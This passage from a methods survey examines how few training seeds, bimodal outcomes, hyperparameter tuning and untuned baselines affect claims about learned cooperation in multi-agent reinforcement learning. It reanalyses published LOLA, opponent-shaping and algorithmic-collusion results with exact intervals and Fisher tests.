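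Playing more games within each run doesn't make up for having few runs. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran 100 evaluation games with each trained pair, which measures that pair's behaviour precisely but doesn't show what another seed would have produced. Suppose four of five trained pairs cooperate and the fifth defects. Treating their 500 games as independent would give a cooperation rate of 80%, plus or minus 3.5 points, but the five runs support only an interval from 28% to 99%. Counting the two agents in a pair as separate samples causes a similar error, because they trained together and usually share an outcome.

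Badjatiya and colleagues state in their reproducibility checklist that they did not fix any seeds, so nobody can repeat one of their runs exactly, for instance to find out why it went wrong. This doesn't make their estimate of how often the method works any less reliable, because 20 runs are an equally good random sample whether or not the seeds are recorded.

### What a given number of runs can show

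Suppose that each run ends in reciprocity with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that all $n$ runs in an experiment do so. The exact 95% interval for $p$ excludes values that would make such a result less than 2.5% likely. Its lower end therefore solves $p^n = 0.025$:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}.$$

If a failure strikes a fraction $f$ of runs, the probability that an experiment misses it altogether is $(1-f)^n$.

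| Runs, all successful | Lower end of the 95% interval | Chance of missing a failure in 1 run of 5 | Chance of missing a failure in 1 run of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 69% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 83% | 1% | 36% |
| 50 | 93% | below 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 96% | below 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 99% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Five successes in five runs are compatible with a method that fails half the time. An experiment needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if one run in five fails, 59 if one in twenty fails, and 299 if one in a hundred fails. The calculation assumes that nobody chose the settings because these runs went well.

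The same bounds apply to defection. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, both independent learners earned 1.00 per round in all five runs, with an interval of ±0.00, but the true share of such runs that end in defection could still be as low as 48%. Bertrand and colleagues have much better evidence for their negative result. None of their 100 runs cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.2, so the true share of runs that cooperate at any one learning rate is probably below 4%.

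The confidence interval for the share of runs that succeed is widest when about half of them do. With 100 runs per setting and a true share near one half, the estimate could be off by about ten percentage points either way, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two settings could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues used 20 runs per point in their plot of how often agents find tit-for-tat. Ten successes out of 20 would give an interval from 27% to 73%. The plot is therefore reliable where one method always succeeds and another always fails, but much less so where success rates fall in between.

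Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if two methods had the same success rate. With five runs per method, five successes against one is just significant at the usual 5% level (4.8%), but five against two is not (17%). With ten runs per method, ten successes against five is significant (3%), but ten against six is not (9%).

Small experiments can still establish large effects. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' modified dilemma, where the shaper receives extra reward for mutual cooperation, all ten baseline pairs defected and all five shaped pairs cooperated. A split this clean would occur by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. The result shows that the shaper, with its altered payoffs, changed the outcome, but five successes are too few to show that the method nearly always works, since the 95% confidence interval for its success rate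 extends down to 48%.

### Two kinds of run behind one mean

In the standard IPD, two cooperating agents average −1 per round, two defecting agents average −2, and a pair in which only one agent defects averages −1.5. A mean of −1.2 over many pairs could therefore result from every agent cooperating 80% of the time, or from 80% of the pairs always cooperating while the rest never do.

This ambiguity arises in Badjatiya and colleagues' results for LOLA, which they trained with sampled gradients as a baseline. The mean over 20 runs was about −1.2, and they write that the agents move towards cooperation "but occasionally defect". They also report substantial variance between runs, which fits better with a few pairs defecting nearly all the time than with typical agents defecting now and then, as the quoted phrase literally suggests.

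Foerster and colleagues published a standard deviation with each mean for LOLA, which makes it possible to reconstruct runs that fit their results. The last column below, which they did not report, gives one set of 50 runs that could have produced the published figures after rounding.

| Learners | Published mean | Published standard deviation | A set of 50 pairs that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, exact gradients | −1.98 | 0.14 | 1 at −1, 49 at −2 |
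| Independent, sampled gradients | −1.98 | 0.00 | 50 at −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | −1.06 | 0.19 | 48 at −1.02, 2 at −2 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | −1.17 | 0.34 | 43 at −1.03, 7 at −2 |

Other sets would fit too, but for sampled-gradient LOLA they can't look very different. If values lie between −2 and −1 and have mean $m$, their standard deviation is at most

$$\sqrt{(-1-m)(m+2)}.$$

At $m = -1.17$ the maximum standard deviation is 0.38, reached only when 83% of pairs are at exactly −1 and 17% at exactly −2. The published 0.34 is about 90% of that maximum, so if it describes pair averages, most pairs must have been near −1 or −2. If Foerster and colleagues instead calculated it over individual agents, some of the spread could come from pairs in which one agent exploited the other.

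The independent learners had the same mean reward, −1.98, with exact and sampled gradients. Every pair seems to have defected in the sampled experiment, with a little randomness left in their choices, while one pair in 50 probably cooperated in the exact one.

The "TFT" score of 20.8% for the exact-gradient learners is compatible with this if it counts the situations in which both agents move as TFT players would. A defecting pair would then score 20%. A cooperating pair that plays grim trigger would score 60%, because it matches TFT in the opening round, after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. Forty-nine pairs at 20% and one at 60% average exactly 20.8%. This is weak support, since LOLA's 81.0%, counted this way, would not correspond to a whole number of situations.

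If the reconstruction is correct, independent learners with exact gradients reached cooperation from one of 50 random starts, which gives an interval of 0.05% to 11% for the cooperation rate. Wolfe and Plotkin's 1,000 pairs of noisy gradient learners, which used simpler strategies, cooperated 1.1% of the time. Cooperation between independent gradient learners in this game therefore seems rare but possible, and the usual statement that they learn to defect slightly overstates the evidence.

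In the Coin Game, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, averaged over ten runs. That average could arise if every pair was near 80%, or if six pairs took only their own colour and four took coins indiscriminately, at 50%. The standard error would be about eight percentage points with the six-four split and much smaller if every pair was near 80%, so a reader who can measure the shaded band in the published plot can tell which is more likely.

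This kind of check is impossible when a paper reports no measure of spread. Foerster and colleagues concluded that second-order LOLA brings no gain against ordinary LOLA. They based this on payoffs of −1.17 and −1.14 when the two played each other, compared with −1.04 for two ordinary LOLA agents. The table reports no error bars or run count. If there were 50 runs, five or six extra defecting pairs would account for the whole gap.

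### Standard deviations and standard errors

The standard deviation measures how much runs differ from one another. The standard error measures how much the mean would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. For $n$ runs with results $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

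As the number of runs grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while the standard deviation settles at a fixed value. With ten runs, a band of one standard error is about a third as wide as a band of one standard deviation, and with 300 runs it is about a seventeenth as wide. The "shaded deviations" that Letcher and colleagues plot around their 300-run averages could be either. Foerster and colleagues use standard deviations for the IPD, standard errors for the Coin Game and 95% confidence intervals for a tournament against older algorithms, so readers can't compare the widths of the bands even within that paper.

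Willi and colleagues also use both, but the error bars in their tables don't measure variation in cooperation. COLA's value of 1.06 ± 0.09 in the IPD measures how inconsistent the updates are, and the standard deviation is over ten trainings of the networks that compute those updates. This standard deviation could be small even if the agents trained with those networks cooperated in some runs and defected in others.

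Neither measure describes two clusters well. For sampled-gradient LOLA, one standard deviation around the mean reaches from −1.51 to −0.83, although no pair can average more than −1. The standard error is about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval from −1.26 to −1.08. If the reconstruction above is right, hardly any pair had an average in that interval. The interval is correct for the mean, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range where a typical pair ends up.

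Garcia Segura and colleagues' results for chicken are an even clearer example. In every baseline run, one learner swerves and the other goes straight, for payoffs of about 1 and 3. Over ten runs, each learner averaged 2.00 ± 0.58. The paper describes the 0.58 as a standard deviation in the text but as a 95% interval in the table's caption. The caption must be closer, because five runs at 3 and five at 1 would have a standard deviation of 1.05 and a 95% interval of ±0.65 (1.96 standard errors). The reported interval, from 1.42 to 2.58, contains none of either learner's ten payoffs.

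Even with ten runs, an even split leaves an interval from 19% to 81% for how often each equilibrium occurs.

The paper's stag hunt results have a similar problem. Two players do best in this game by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt hares instead. The baseline average was 1.30 ± 0.52, and the paper also reports that 90% of runs ended with both players hunting hares. Nine runs at about 1 and one at about 4 would give this average. The lower end of the interval, 0.78, is less than any of those runs would have earned. Reporting that one run in ten found the better equilibrium would be shorter and more informative than giving the average and interval.

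A standard deviation can help readers work out the number of failures when there are only two possible outcomes. Weis and colleagues paired agents that had learned extortion and found that some of the five pairs later collapsed to mutual defection, but did not state how many. Their payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, so one collapsed pair would give a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45, and two would give 0.6 and 0.55. If all five pairs had declined to 0.6, the standard deviation would be close to zero.

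### Interquartile means and the bootstrap

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argued that researchers were drawing conclusions from too few runs and ignoring the uncertainty in their scores. They recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They designed it for benchmarks that pool scores from many tasks, such as 26 Atari games. On such benchmarks, extreme scores in a few games can dominate the mean, and the median ignores most of the data.

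When a study has one task and two kinds of outcome, trimming removes the runs that matter. The table assumes that cooperating pairs earn −1 and defecting pairs earn −2.

| Share of runs that cooperate | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1 |
| 80% | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1 |
| 60% | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1 |
| 40% | −1.6 | −1.7 | −2 |
| 20% | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2 |
| 0% | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2 |

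A method that fails in one run out of five gets the same interquartile mean as one that never fails. In the reconstructed LOLA results, the interquartile means would be −1.02 for exact gradients and −1.03 for sampled gradients, so the seven defecting pairs would barely affect them. The ordinary mean is preferable here because a reader who knows that there are only two outcomes can use it to calculate the exact share of cooperating runs.

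Agarwal and colleagues also recommended bootstrap intervals. To make one, a program repeatedly draws $n$ runs at random from the $n$ available, allowing repeats, and calculates the average of each draw. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. In a benchmark with several tasks, the program resamples the runs of each task separately.

The bootstrap can't produce an outcome that never occurred in the original runs. If all five runs cooperate, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width, although the true share of cooperative runs could be as low as 48%. If four of five cooperate, about a third of the resamples contain no failure, and the bootstrap interval for the share extends from 40% to 100%, whereas the exact interval starts at 28%. The problem shrinks as the number of runs grows, but many studies with neural networks train only three to ten groups.

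*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) later adapted this advice to games in which agents share a goal, and proposed ten runs per task. Patterson and colleagues discuss tolerance intervals, which are meant to contain a stated proportion of future runs rather than the mean. This is closer to what someone studying reciprocity needs. But if more than a few runs fall into each cluster, a tolerance interval for 90% of runs stretches from defection to cooperation without showing how many runs lie at each end.

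Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which suit the IPD much better. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible value. When the runs form two clusters, the curve is flat between them, and its height there is the share of runs that cooperate.

### Reporting the share of reciprocating runs

For a bimodal outcome, the most useful number is the share of runs that reciprocate, reported as a count with an exact interval. If the reconstruction is right, 43 of 50 LOLA pairs cooperated with sampled gradients (86%, interval 73% to 94%) and 48 of 50 with exact gradients (96%, interval 86% to 99.5%). The intervals overlap, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.16. Even 50 runs per method would therefore not settle whether sampling makes failure more common, and the two means alone would not show this uncertainty.

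Reporting the share of runs that learn to reciprocate requires a rule for deciding which runs count, and high reward isn't enough. All 20 runs that Badjatiya and colleagues trained with their status-quo loss seem to have cooperated in the IPD, since their mean reward was −1.0 with almost no variance. But Zhao and colleagues point out that agents trained this way defect after any round in which only one player cooperated, which Zhao and colleagues don't count as reciprocity. Because the cut-offs in their own rule are somewhat arbitrary, they also publish the average cooperation probabilities. Those averages mix successful and failed runs, so publishing the probabilities for each run would be better still.

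Plotting every run avoids having to choose a cut-off in advance. Foerster and colleagues did this for the exact-gradient IPD in 2017. Each point in their plot shows both agents' chances of cooperating in one situation in one run. Letcher and colleagues used the same kind of plot for 50 of their 300 runs, and it shows that most LOLA pairs play something like TFT. But the points for nearly identical policies overlap, and Letcher and colleagues note that those for the opening move are all hidden in one corner. A reader therefore can't count the runs, or check whether the pair that cooperates in one situation is the same pair that retaliates in another. A count across all 300 runs would have given the share of successful runs to within six percentage points, but Letcher and colleagues report only that the agents "mostly" succeed.

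A simpler plot would show each agent as one point, with its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperates on one axis and its chance of cooperating after its partner defects on the other. Reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and defectors would fall in three different corners. For the Coin Game, the axes could be a pair's score when playing each other and its score against an agent that always defects. Shifting overlapping points slightly, or printing the number of runs in each corner, would show how many runs ended there.

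Some experiments need more than two categories. One agent may exploit the other, or a language model may stop producing valid moves, and counting either as defection would misstate what went wrong. The share of runs that cooperate can also change during training. Weis and colleagues' extortionists first moved towards cooperation and then, in some runs, fell back, so a count taken at the peak would have been higher than one taken at the end. Plotting the share over time shows when these failures happen, which a single count cannot show.

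## Tuning, baselines and repeated experiments

Five successes in five runs are good evidence for a method only if nobody chose its settings because those runs went well. Researchers often try several learning rates, look-ahead rates or batch sizes and report whichever produced the most cooperation. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, report the settings under which agents found tit-for-tat most often. This can make a method look more reliable than it is, or better than an equally good one.

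### The best of many settings

Suppose a method reaches reciprocity in half of all runs, whatever its settings. A researcher tries several settings, trains a few runs at each and reports the share of successful runs at the best one. The table shows what the researcher would report on average.

| Settings tried | 5 runs per setting | 20 runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 63% |
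| 10 | 83% | 67% |
| 20 | 89% | 71% |

The method is equally good in every row. With 20 settings and five runs each, there is even a 47% chance that at least one setting succeeds every time. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. If $\bar{G}_h$ is the average result of the runs at setting $h$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar{G}_h\big] \;\ge\; \max_h \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{G}_h\big].$$

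The left side is what the researcher reports on average, and the right side is how well the best setting really performs.

Suppose the researcher compares this method with a baseline that also succeeds half the time. If each gets five runs at a single setting, the new method will be significantly better by Fisher's exact test about 1% of the time. If the researcher reports the best of 20 settings for the new method but leaves the baseline at its defaults, this rises to about 10%.

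The usual remedy is to choose the setting on one set of seeds and report results on another. In the example, fresh runs would bring the average back to 50%. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) report that the best settings they found for Acrobot, a simple control task, performed more than four times worse on new seeds than on the seeds used for tuning. They add that it is almost impossible to know which seeds a published study used for tuning and which it used for reporting results.

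Rerunning the chosen setting with fresh seeds corrects the reported share of successful runs, but the researcher may still have picked the wrong setting. Suppose one of the 20 settings succeeds in 80% of runs and the other 19 succeed in half. With five runs per setting and ties broken at random, the researcher picks the best setting in only 31% of experiments. In the rest, the fresh seeds give an accurate estimate for a setting that succeeds only half the time, which understates how well the method can perform. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that tuned on two of six tasks and then evaluated on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more when tuning used three seeds per setting than when it used 100.

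Patterson and colleagues suggest repeating the whole search to see how much its result varies. With 20 settings and 10 runs each, 100 repeats would take 20,000 runs, so they resample the original 200 instead. For each setting, they draw ten runs with replacement from its original ten. They then record the best average across settings and repeat the process. This shows how much the best result depends on luck, but it doesn't remove the bias. By the inequality above, the average of the resampled maxima can't be lower than the original maximum. Scoring each chosen setting only on runs left out of the resample would avoid this bias.

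### Tuned methods and untuned baselines

People who design an algorithm know how to make it work, but they rarely know a rival's algorithm as well. Patterson and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up method called DeepQ, which is an ordinary Q-learner with a neural network. On the Lunar Lander task, DeepQ clearly beat a public implementation of DQN, a well-known method of the same kind. That implementation's default settings came from another task, and DQN performed much better once the researchers retuned it for Lunar Lander.

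One recommended minimum is to test the same number of settings for every algorithm. An independent policy-gradient learner has one learning rate, while LOLA also has a look-ahead rate. If the independent learner is tested with six learning rates, LOLA should be tested with six combinations, such as three learning rates with two look-ahead rates. This is fair to the baseline but puts LOLA at a disadvantage, since two look-ahead rates could easily miss the range that works.

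Even when a baseline and a new method are tuned over the same number of settings, showing that the baseline fails takes much more evidence than showing that the new method works, because the failure has to hold at every reasonable setting and a success is needed at only one. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA defects in the Coin Game. Their result is more convincing because they tried eight look-ahead rates, though an untried combination of settings might still have worked.

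Theory can sometimes replace a hyperparameter sweep. For independent learners with exact gradients that share a small learning rate, the exact rate changes how long learning takes but hardly affects where it ends. Lowering the rate further would therefore not make runs that end in defection cooperate, and the comparison with LOLA in the memory-one game doesn't depend on a badly tuned baseline. Nobody has a comparable argument for neural networks in the Coin Game.

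### What one good setting can prove

Tuning is legitimate if the claim is that something is possible. Most LOLA pairs with exact gradients learned to cooperate, which shows that selfish gradient learners don't have to end up defecting, even though LOLA agents do defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. Showing that reciprocity can emerge requires only one setting, and strictly speaking only one run, so picking the best run doesn't weaken that claim.

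Patterson and colleagues give two more reasons to tune a new method heavily. If it still performs badly, the problem is probably the algorithm. And if nobody has studied its hyperparameters yet, testing it with near-optimal settings can show what it might achieve once someone finds a way to choose them automatically.

Tuning becomes a problem when people treat a result showing that an effect is possible as a success rate, a ranking or a prediction. Estimating the success rate at the chosen setting requires fresh seeds, and ranking methods requires tuning the baselines with the same effort. Predicting what will happen with a new partner requires fixing the settings in advance, because most agents can't run a sweep against the partner they will meet. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper exploited all three of its partners, but the researchers tuned it separately for each. Doing this outside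 a simulation would require resetting the partner's memory and learning before every trial.

### How much a method depends on tuning

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm gains from separate tuning in each environment. Their measure carries over easily to cooperation. Let $C(e,h)$ be the share of runs that reciprocate in game $e$ at setting $h$, and let $n$ be the number of games. The sensitivity is

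$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_e \max_h C(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_e C(e,h).$$

The first term is the average share of runs when each game uses its own best setting, and the second is the average when all games use the single setting that works best across them. Adkins and colleagues use returns instead, which they first rescale so that the 5th percentile in each environment becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Shares already lie between 0 and 1, so they don't need rescaling.

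This example uses invented shares for a method like LOLA in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the second with payoffs ten times larger. LOLA's correction grows with the payoffs, so a look-ahead rate of 0.1 in the second game acts like a rate of 1 in the first if the second game's learning rate is also ten times smaller.

| Look-ahead rate | Original payoffs | Payoffs ten times larger | Average |
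|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 25% |

When the rate is tuned separately for each game, the method succeeds 90% of the time. The best single rate for both games is 1, which succeeds 65% of the time on average, so $\Phi$ is 25 percentage points. A paper that tuned the rate for each game would report two excellent results but not this gap.

$\Phi$ can be zero even when most settings fail. By Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, Q-learners that explore more need a higher discount factor to cooperate, whatever the payoffs. The lowest exploration rate is therefore at least as good as any other in every game, so choosing a separate rate for each game gains nothing and $\Phi$ is zero, even if all the higher rates lead to defection. Patterson and colleagues also describe drawing settings at random to see how much the results vary. A rate picked at random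 from the table would succeed 43% of the time with the original payoffs. That figure depends on which rates are in the draw, so it is useful only if the researcher can justify the range.

Adkins and colleagues also define the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, which is the number of hyperparameters someone must tune separately for each environment to get 95% of the fully tuned performance. It is one in the example because only the look-ahead rate varies.

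They tested both measures on PPO, the policy-gradient method that Garcia Segura and colleagues used for language models. They did over 4.3 million training runs, covering 625 settings in five simulated robot tasks, with and without various ways of rescaling what the algorithm receives. None of the changes both improved performance and reduced sensitivity. Rescaling the advantages, which measure how much better an action did than expected, improved performance after tuning but made PPO more dependent on tuning. This is surprising because rescaling is supposed to make an algorithm less dependent on the size of the rewards. In the invented example, dividing the payoffs by ten would remove the sensitivity, but real tasks differ in more than scale.

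These measures depend on the choice of environments. Adkins and colleagues point out that adding easy environments, in which every hyperparameter setting works, makes an algorithm look less sensitive. They also excluded settings at which more than 10% of runs diverged and, for the remaining settings, averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. A study of cooperation should count a diverged run as a failure to reciprocate, or a method that often diverges could get a good score.

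If each of Garcia Segura and colleagues' three partners counts as an environment, only the first term of $\Phi$ is known for their shaper. The second term would require results for one configuration against all three partners.

Later work suggests that tuning only the learning rate isn't enough. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters. In continuous control these often changed from one dataset to another, but in 54 Atari games the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. These are single-agent tasks, so they can't show which settings matter for reciprocity. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) concludes that such sensitivity casts doubt on any published ranking of algorithms, and recommends comparing algorithms only on environments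 that nobody used for development. In social dilemmas, that could mean tuning on one set of payoffs and testing on another.

### Seven seeds and ten in Coopetition-Gym

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms in 20 games that mix cooperation with competition, using seven seeds each. When they extended the study to ten seeds, returns in one game, PlatformEcosystem, fell by 59% to 93% for four algorithms. One was a version of LOLA. The other three, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG, are related methods in which each agent's value estimates use the other agents' observations during training.

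Adding three seeds to the first seven could not change an ordinary mean this much. The returns that Pant and Yu describe are positive, so three new runs could lower the mean by at most 30%, even if they earned nothing. The figures must therefore compare different sets of runs, such as the old ones with the new ones, or use a summary like the median, which can jump from one cluster to another. Either way, seven seeds were not enough to show reliably how these algorithms perform in this game.

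Pant and Yu saw what appeared to be two clusters of returns, at roughly 2,500 to 3,400 and roughly 42,000 to 117,000. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample is from the closest distribution with a single peak. With 16 results per algorithm, they found evidence of more than one peak for MATD3 (p = 0.0036) and MADDPG (p = 0.005), but not for M3DDPG (p = 0.35). They report no dip test for LOLA.

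Running the test before claiming two clusters is good practice, but Pant and Yu got their 16 results by pooling runs in which agents received their own payoff, a weighted mix of everyone's payoffs or the group average. Two clusters could therefore reflect the different rewards rather than the seeds. The result for M3DDPG also doesn't show that its returns have a single peak, since 16 results may be too few to detect two.

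The LOLA result is weak evidence of how LOLA performs in the prisoner's dilemma. Pant and Yu class it as an independent learner, meaning one that trains without centralised information, and give it a look-ahead of several steps. They took settings from the original papers where possible and kept them fixed in all 20 games. This treats the algorithms equally, but it is risky for LOLA because the effect of its look-ahead rate depends on the size of the payoffs. Foerster and colleagues' agents earned between −3 and 0 per round, while returns in PlatformEcosystem run to tens of thousands per game. Unless the code rescales rewards, the same look-ahead rate could have a very different effect.

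Return can fall without a fall in reciprocity. The platform's audit of what happens when one agent cuts its cooperation uses fixed actions, not the trained agents' own responses. It gave identical results for every algorithm, so it can't identify which agents reciprocate.

Pant and Yu investigated another failure more convincingly. In a game with six agents, MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG broke down numerically, and too high a learning rate seemed a plausible cause. They trained each method at three learning rates, the highest 100 times the lowest, with three kinds of reward and five seeds. All 135 runs broke down at step 120, which rules out the learning rate as the cause within that range. Claims about failing baselines need this kind of evidence. The implementation could still be the cause, since every run broke down at the same step.

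### What a cooperation rate measures

Garrido-Merchán argues that a reported cooperation rate reflects the agents' architecture, the discount factor and "seed availability" at least as much as the algorithm. On this view, a comparison that varies the algorithm without stating these three is not controlled, even if it is carefully tuned.

"Seed availability" refers to a random signal that both agents can observe, such as a public coin flip before each round, and not to the number of training seeds. With this signal, agents can take turns at random. On heads, the first agent defects and the second cooperates, and on tails they swap roles. Agents that randomise separately can't coordinate like this. The signal therefore lets agents sustain more outcomes as equilibria, whereas training with 50 seeds instead of five only gives a better estimate of how often each outcome occurs.

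Agents can't reciprocate without memory, and their network architecture determines what they can remember. If a paper compares a new algorithm that uses a recurrent network with an old one that uses a memoryless network, the difference in results may come entirely from memory rather than the algorithm.

Garrido-Merchán's warning is sound, but the argument doesn't justify "at least as much", because it concerns which equilibria exist, not how much each factor contributes. Foerster and colleagues gave both kinds of learner the same kind of policy and the same discount factor, yet LOLA pairs mostly cooperated while independent learners defected, so the algorithm made nearly all the difference there. The warning applies more strongly to comparisons across papers, where memory, discounting and network design often change together. Zhao and colleagues' experiments also support it: LOLA found tit-for-tat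 in every run with a tabular policy but often failed with a neural network.

### Would self-interested owners choose cooperative settings?

In most experiments, one researcher sets the hyperparameters of both agents. Outside the laboratory, each agent may have a different owner, who would choose the settings that earn the most. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat this choice as a separate game in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*.

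In a study by Carissimo and colleagues, each owner runs a Q-learning seller that sets a price from 0 to 6 each round, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Each owner picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each, which gives 1,000 settings per owner and a million pairs of settings. The researchers simulated every pair 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. An owner's payoff is the average profit over all the rounds, including what the seller loses while it is still learning.

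In the one equilibrium found, neither owner gains by changing settings. Both choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22, and prices end up noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs of settings on the Pareto frontier, where neither owner can earn more without the other earning less, are all asymmetric. One seller has a high learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, while the other has low values for all three and earns more.

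Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require owners to coordinate their settings. They also say that letting exploration decay, as in earlier pricing studies, is not a best response. But their grid contains only constant exploration rates, so the simulations don't test a decaying schedule directly. Maximization bias could also affect the results, because each best response is the highest of 1,000 averages, each taken over 40 runs. Long runs reduce the noise in these averages, but the exact equilibrium could still shift with new seeds.

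Two other studies have similar results. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), agents choose between routes that get slower as more agents use them. The group does best if every agent uses a learning rate of about 0.6, but an owner who expects the others to use that rate should choose about 0.01 for their own agent. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), owners choose pricing strategies and learning rates for their agents, and the results are averaged over 4,000 runs. Raising a seller's learning rate tended to help its opponent more, even when the seller did about as well with a lower rate.

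None of these studies uses the prisoner's dilemma, and opponent shaping may give owners better incentives. We can use Foerster and colleagues' payoffs for mixed pairs to work out whether an owner would choose an independent learner or LOLA. Each cell gives the owner's average reward per round.

| Owner's choice | Partner is an independent learner | Partner is LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
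| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA gives a higher payoff whichever partner the owner expects, so two selfish owners would both choose it and their agents would mostly cooperate. Hutter's results suggest the same for the look-ahead rate. Against a partner with a rate of 1 or 3, an agent gets a slightly higher payoff with a rate of 3, and two agents with a rate of 3 cooperate almost perfectly.

But these choices are very limited, and the payoffs are reported without error bars. Owners who could pick any algorithm might prefer one that exploits its partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper earned almost four times as much against an independent learner as a second independent learner would have. An owner who expected to meet independent learners would therefore choose the shaper, at least if the owner could tune it for each partner. To find out whether agents would still cooperate when owners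 have such choices, someone would have to pair all the main algorithms with one another over a range of settings, as Carissimo and colleagues did for sellers.

### Independent replications

When a different team re-runs a method at its published settings with new seeds, it in effect carries out the second stage of tuning. If the original researchers picked a setting that did well because of lucky seeds, the new runs should do worse. Such replications of cooperation results in social dilemmas are rare, and most come from people developing a competing method.

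Lee and colleagues ran the broadest set of repeated experiments. They closely reproduced the memory-one results for LOLA and outer POLA but had mixed success with methods that learn from sampled games. Zhao and colleagues did not reproduce LOLA's cooperation in the Coin Game, though they changed several other things at the same time. Both teams were preparing to compare these methods with their own, the situation in which Patterson and colleagues warn of bias. Lee and colleagues limited that risk by fixing nearly all their criteria in advance, but they used so few runs per check that a failed replication could be due to chance, as the original success could have been.

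Silverio and colleagues, in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated experiments with GovSim, in which language-model agents share a common resource. The original study found that agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Silverio and colleagues got the same improvement but attributed it mainly to the numerical instructions in the prompt rather than to this reasoning. Across other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently beat abstract ethical ones. The agents did not train on the game, so the study does not measure how often learning leads to reciprocity.
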